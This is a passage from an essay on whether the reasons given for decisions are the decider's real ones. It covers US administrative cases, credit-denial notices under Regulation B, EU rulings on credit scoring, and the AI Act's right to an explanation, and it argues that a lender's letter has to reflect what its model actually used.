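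Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban was meant for lawyers in court, not for the official in charge. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." If reasons could be added later, people who challenge a decision and the courts that review it would have to deal with a justification that keeps changing.

Nielsen had full authority, and nobody doubted that she had read her memorandum and agreed with it, so her reasons passed the authority and review tests of adoption. The Court still would not treat them as reasons for a decision that someone else had made nine months earlier on another ground. If the same approach applied to judges, a judge who agreed with a clerk's new argument after publishing the opinion would have to issue a new ruling to rely on it.

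### The one who decides must hear

An official can hardly adopt reasons without knowing something about the case. A dispute over the fees that livestock dealers charged at the Kansas City stockyards led the Supreme Court to consider how much the official must know. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, signed an order in 1933 setting maximum fees. The dealers claimed that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had taken his conclusions from his staff.

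In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court ruled that this, if true, would make the order invalid. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Wallace didn't have to attend the hearing, and subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence that justified it. This is close to the review test, but it requires the decider to consider the evidence as well as the draft.

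Wallace then had to testify. The record was enormous, and the Court later said he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift." He had also read the dealers' brief and talked to his officials. When the case returned in 1938, the Court accepted this level of review but still ruled against him, by six votes to one according to OpenJurist. The officials who had argued the government's side had also written the findings, which Wallace signed with a few changes. The dealers never had a chance to see or answer them. More than fifty years later, Judge Newton did much the same in Jefferson's death-penalty case.

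By 1941 Wallace had reconsidered the fees and reached the same result, and the dealers' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he had decided. This time the Court upheld the order and said the questioning should never have happened. Frankfurter compared Wallace to a judge, who may not be cross-examined about how he reached a ruling.

The 1936 and 1941 rulings fit together awkwardly, because an official must consider the evidence but the people affected normally can't ask whether he did. Courts presume that he did his duty, as they did for the Canadian judge who copied his reasons and, in the Netherlands, for the Yukos arbitrators. The presumption is practical, because a secretary who signs hundreds of orders could otherwise spend much of his time testifying about them. It also means that courts mostly enforce the rule against officials who leave evidence that they broke it. The presumption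 resembles the convention, which Adrian Vermeule defended, that courts don't look behind a judge's opinion.

### When the stated reason is contrived

Courts set aside the presumption if there is strong evidence of bad faith, as in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. According to his memorandum, the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

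Emails and testimony from officials showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, months before any department requested it. His staff looked for another department that would ask for it, tried two offices without success, and then helped to arrange the request from the Department of Justice. That department showed little interest in the data afterwards and declined to discuss other ways of getting it.

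Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, accepted that a citizenship question could be a reasonable choice and that Ross had evidence to support it. He also accepted that officials may have political motives they don't mention. But the voting-rights explanation was the only one Ross had offered, and Roberts wrote that it "seems to have been contrived". He added that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free." The Court sent the matter back for a genuine explanation, and the government dropped the question a few weeks later.

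Ross's memorandum passes three of the four tests of adoption. He had the authority, he had read the reasons, and he or his staff had chosen the justification before anyone drafted the final text. It fails the fourth test, dependence, because he would evidently have wanted the citizenship question whether or not it helped to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

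Even here, the majority did not require the stated reason to be the real one in every case. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with allowing unstated motives. The majority intervened because the mismatch between the stated and real reasons was extreme and the documents proved it. The Court had also blocked the challengers from questioning Ross, so the case depended on what his staff had put in writing.

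### From a credit score to a letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on Regulation B.

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The bank sends her details to a scoring model, perhaps one bought from a supplier. The model returns a score below the pass mark, along with several reason codes, numbers that stand for the factors that lowered her score the most. Software looks up a phrase for each code and inserts it into a standard letter, which must normally reach her within 30 days of her completed application.

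People made choices at each of these steps, mostly before she applied. The supplier decided which of the model's inputs to group under one code, and someone wrote the phrases. If the supplier's codes don't match the bank's own form, an employee decided which box to tick for each code. A lawyer probably approved the template. Perhaps none of them has seen her application.

The bank also needs a method for picking the main reasons, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* allows more than one. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, which is 160 in this invented example.

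| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 115 | 162 | 47 | 198 | 83 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first method gives missed payments and card balances, and the second gives length of residence and missed payments. Both letters describe the same score, and the bank could defend either. She could not learn from either letter how to pass. If she improved both factors in the first letter to the level of people who barely passed, she would have 150 points and be refused again.

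The commentary still requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the bank refused her because of the age of her car, the letter must say so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

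The same standard applies to human deciders. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the file the officer actually reviewed. Many banks use a score first and an officer afterwards, in which case the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. Suppose she fails at the scoring stage, and the employee who writes to her notices an undisclosed debt in the file. The debt may be an excellent reason to refuse her, but, as under the *Chenery* rule, the letter can't give it as the reason, because she had already been refused on her score.

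The bank is generally responsible for the notice it sends. If it uses an outside firm to send the notice, it isn't liable for that firm's mistakes as long as it gave the firm the right information in time and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors. The bank can't just pass on the factors that a credit bureau lists as having lowered the applicant's credit score, because the statute requires the reasons for the refusal itself.

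### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB issued two circulars about complex models under director Rohit Chopra. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used an algorithm they didn't understand. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary for the financial industry, noted that lenders would be responsible even when someone else had supplied the model.

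The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how lenders word their reasons. The bureau publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were apparently ticking whichever came closest. In one of the circular's examples, a model refuses someone because of her profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. A card company that cut a customer's limit because of where she shopped would probably need to identify the type of shop, because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

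The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports, but told everyone at the bureau not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The circulars only interpreted existing duties, and those duties remain. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones. Under Regulation B itself, a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed." Lenders have lost the circulars' worked examples, and the federal bureau most likely to pursue them has signalled less interest in doing so.

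A more recent change, the CFPB's amendment to Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, limits what applicants can do with an accurate letter. None of the three main changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, alters the notice rules. But one removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group much more than others. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of her postcode may find that the bank's use of postcodes excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the amended regulation, that effect is no longer enough by itself to make the bank liable.

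### When the score is the decision

American credit law requires the lender to explain its decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has sometimes put that duty on the company that produced the credit score.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a woman known in the case as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

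The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone, and a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank made the decision, neither right would have applied to SCHUFA. The bank could have explained its decision only by reporting that SCHUFA's score was low.

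In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned that any other answer would leave a gap in the law, because the lender would owe an explanation it couldn't give, while the agency that could give it would have no duty to do so.

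The Court asked who had settled the result, whatever the formal division of work. Under the same approach, Jerrold Peterson, who wrote rulings in Louisiana prisoners' cases for judges to sign unread, would count as the person who decided them. A clerk would not count as the decider if the judge truly weighs the clerk's recommendation. The phrase "draws strongly" is too vague to settle the cases in between, where a busy person nearly always follows the clerk's recommendation or the score. A bank can also try to avoid the ruling by having an employee look at each score, but this changes little if the employee never disagrees.

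### What the company must explain

The Court of Justice said more about the content of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found that CK could not reliably afford it. The information the agency later gave CK apparently indicated good credit, and CK could not tell from it why the assessment had been unfavourable.

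The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over the algorithm, because hardly anyone could learn much from a formula, or by giving a long description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

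This suggestion is the dependence test in another form. The bank could tell the woman who applied for a car loan that she was 45 points short, and how many of those points she would have gained by clearing her card balances. That is more useful than a list of factors, so long as the bank gets the figures from the model itself and not from a surrogate.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see.

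That gives someone other than the company a chance to compare the explanation with the model. Russia had no such chance in the Yukos arbitration. But this check depends on the customer taking legal action over a contract worth €10 a month, and on an authority having the staff to examine a scoring model.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. *Article 86*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system". If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's ban on purely automated decisions, this right applies even when an employee makes the final decision.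 It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

"High-risk" is a legal category, and Annex III of the Act lists many of the uses that belong to it. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, points out.

The right in Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which in July 2026 postponed much of the Act, did not change that date, but it did postpone the section that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, that section applies from December 2, 2027. Article 86 relies on this classification, so a refused borrower probably can't use the right before then.

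She may have to wait longer, because the 2026 regulation exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If this exemption covers Article 86, as its wording suggests, a bank could keep using a 2026 model without having to give the new explanation. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The GDPR rights that OQ and CK relied on apply throughout.

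### Is the organisation the decider?

On one view, the worry about separate explainers is misplaced, because when a bank uses a model to assess applicants, the bank makes the decision and the model only measures. The bank chose the model, set the pass mark and made it a policy to refuse anyone below it. The staff who draft the letter to an applicant are part of the bank, so the letter gives the decider's own reasons.

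Much of the law supports this view. *Chenery* treats the SEC as the decider, no matter who at the agency wrote its opinion. Regulation B refers to the creditor's reasons, and Article 86 refers to the deployer's decision. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in February 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. A bank's name also stands for an organisation, as Dane thought "the President" does, so it shouldn't matter that an employee wrote the bank's letter.

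This gets responsibility right, and an organisation that could blame its software would have little reason to check it. But it gives only part of the reasons for the decision. The bank did decide to follow the model, presumably because the model predicts repayment well, and that reason is the same for every applicant. The woman who wants a car loan is asking why she fell below the cutoff when others didn't, and the bank as an organisation may never have considered that question. To answer her, it has to draw on the factors behind the model's prediction or make something up.

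In the earlier example, a bank's model refuses everyone in certain postcodes. An employee in the complaints department opens the file of an applicant from one of them, sees a low income and writes, with the bank's authorisation, that income was the reason. A manager reads the letter closely and sincerely agrees. A judge who reviews a clerk's draft this carefully at least cast the vote it explains. The bank's refusal came from the model, so agreement from the staff who read the letter is evidence only that the reason is plausible.

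The bank has some control, since it chose the data, the pass mark and the list of possible reasons before the applicant applied. But the model may have learned the postcode rule from past loans without anyone asking for it. The letter also fails the dependence test, because the model did not use income. Treating the bank as the only decider hides this failure, because everyone at the bank believes the letter and the decider therefore counts as sincere.

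Staff have one advantage over every technical explainer because they can change the result. The complaints employee could set the score aside, look at the application afresh and approve the loan, or refuse it again because of the income. The second refusal would have an honest explanation, provided that the employee was free to decide either way and would have approved the loan if the income had been higher. Roberts gave the Department of Homeland Security the same choice between explaining the old decision truthfully and making a new one. The bank may not keep the old refusal and attach the new reason to it.

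An employee can take the first course only with help from people who can test the model. Many lenders buy their models, and the supplier may disclose no more than SCHUFA did. A bank that buys its model can require access to it in the contract, or can instead use a points table of the kind Cynthia Rudin recommends. Under Regulation B, with or without the circulars, a lender is not excused because it doesn't know the reasons for its model's decision.
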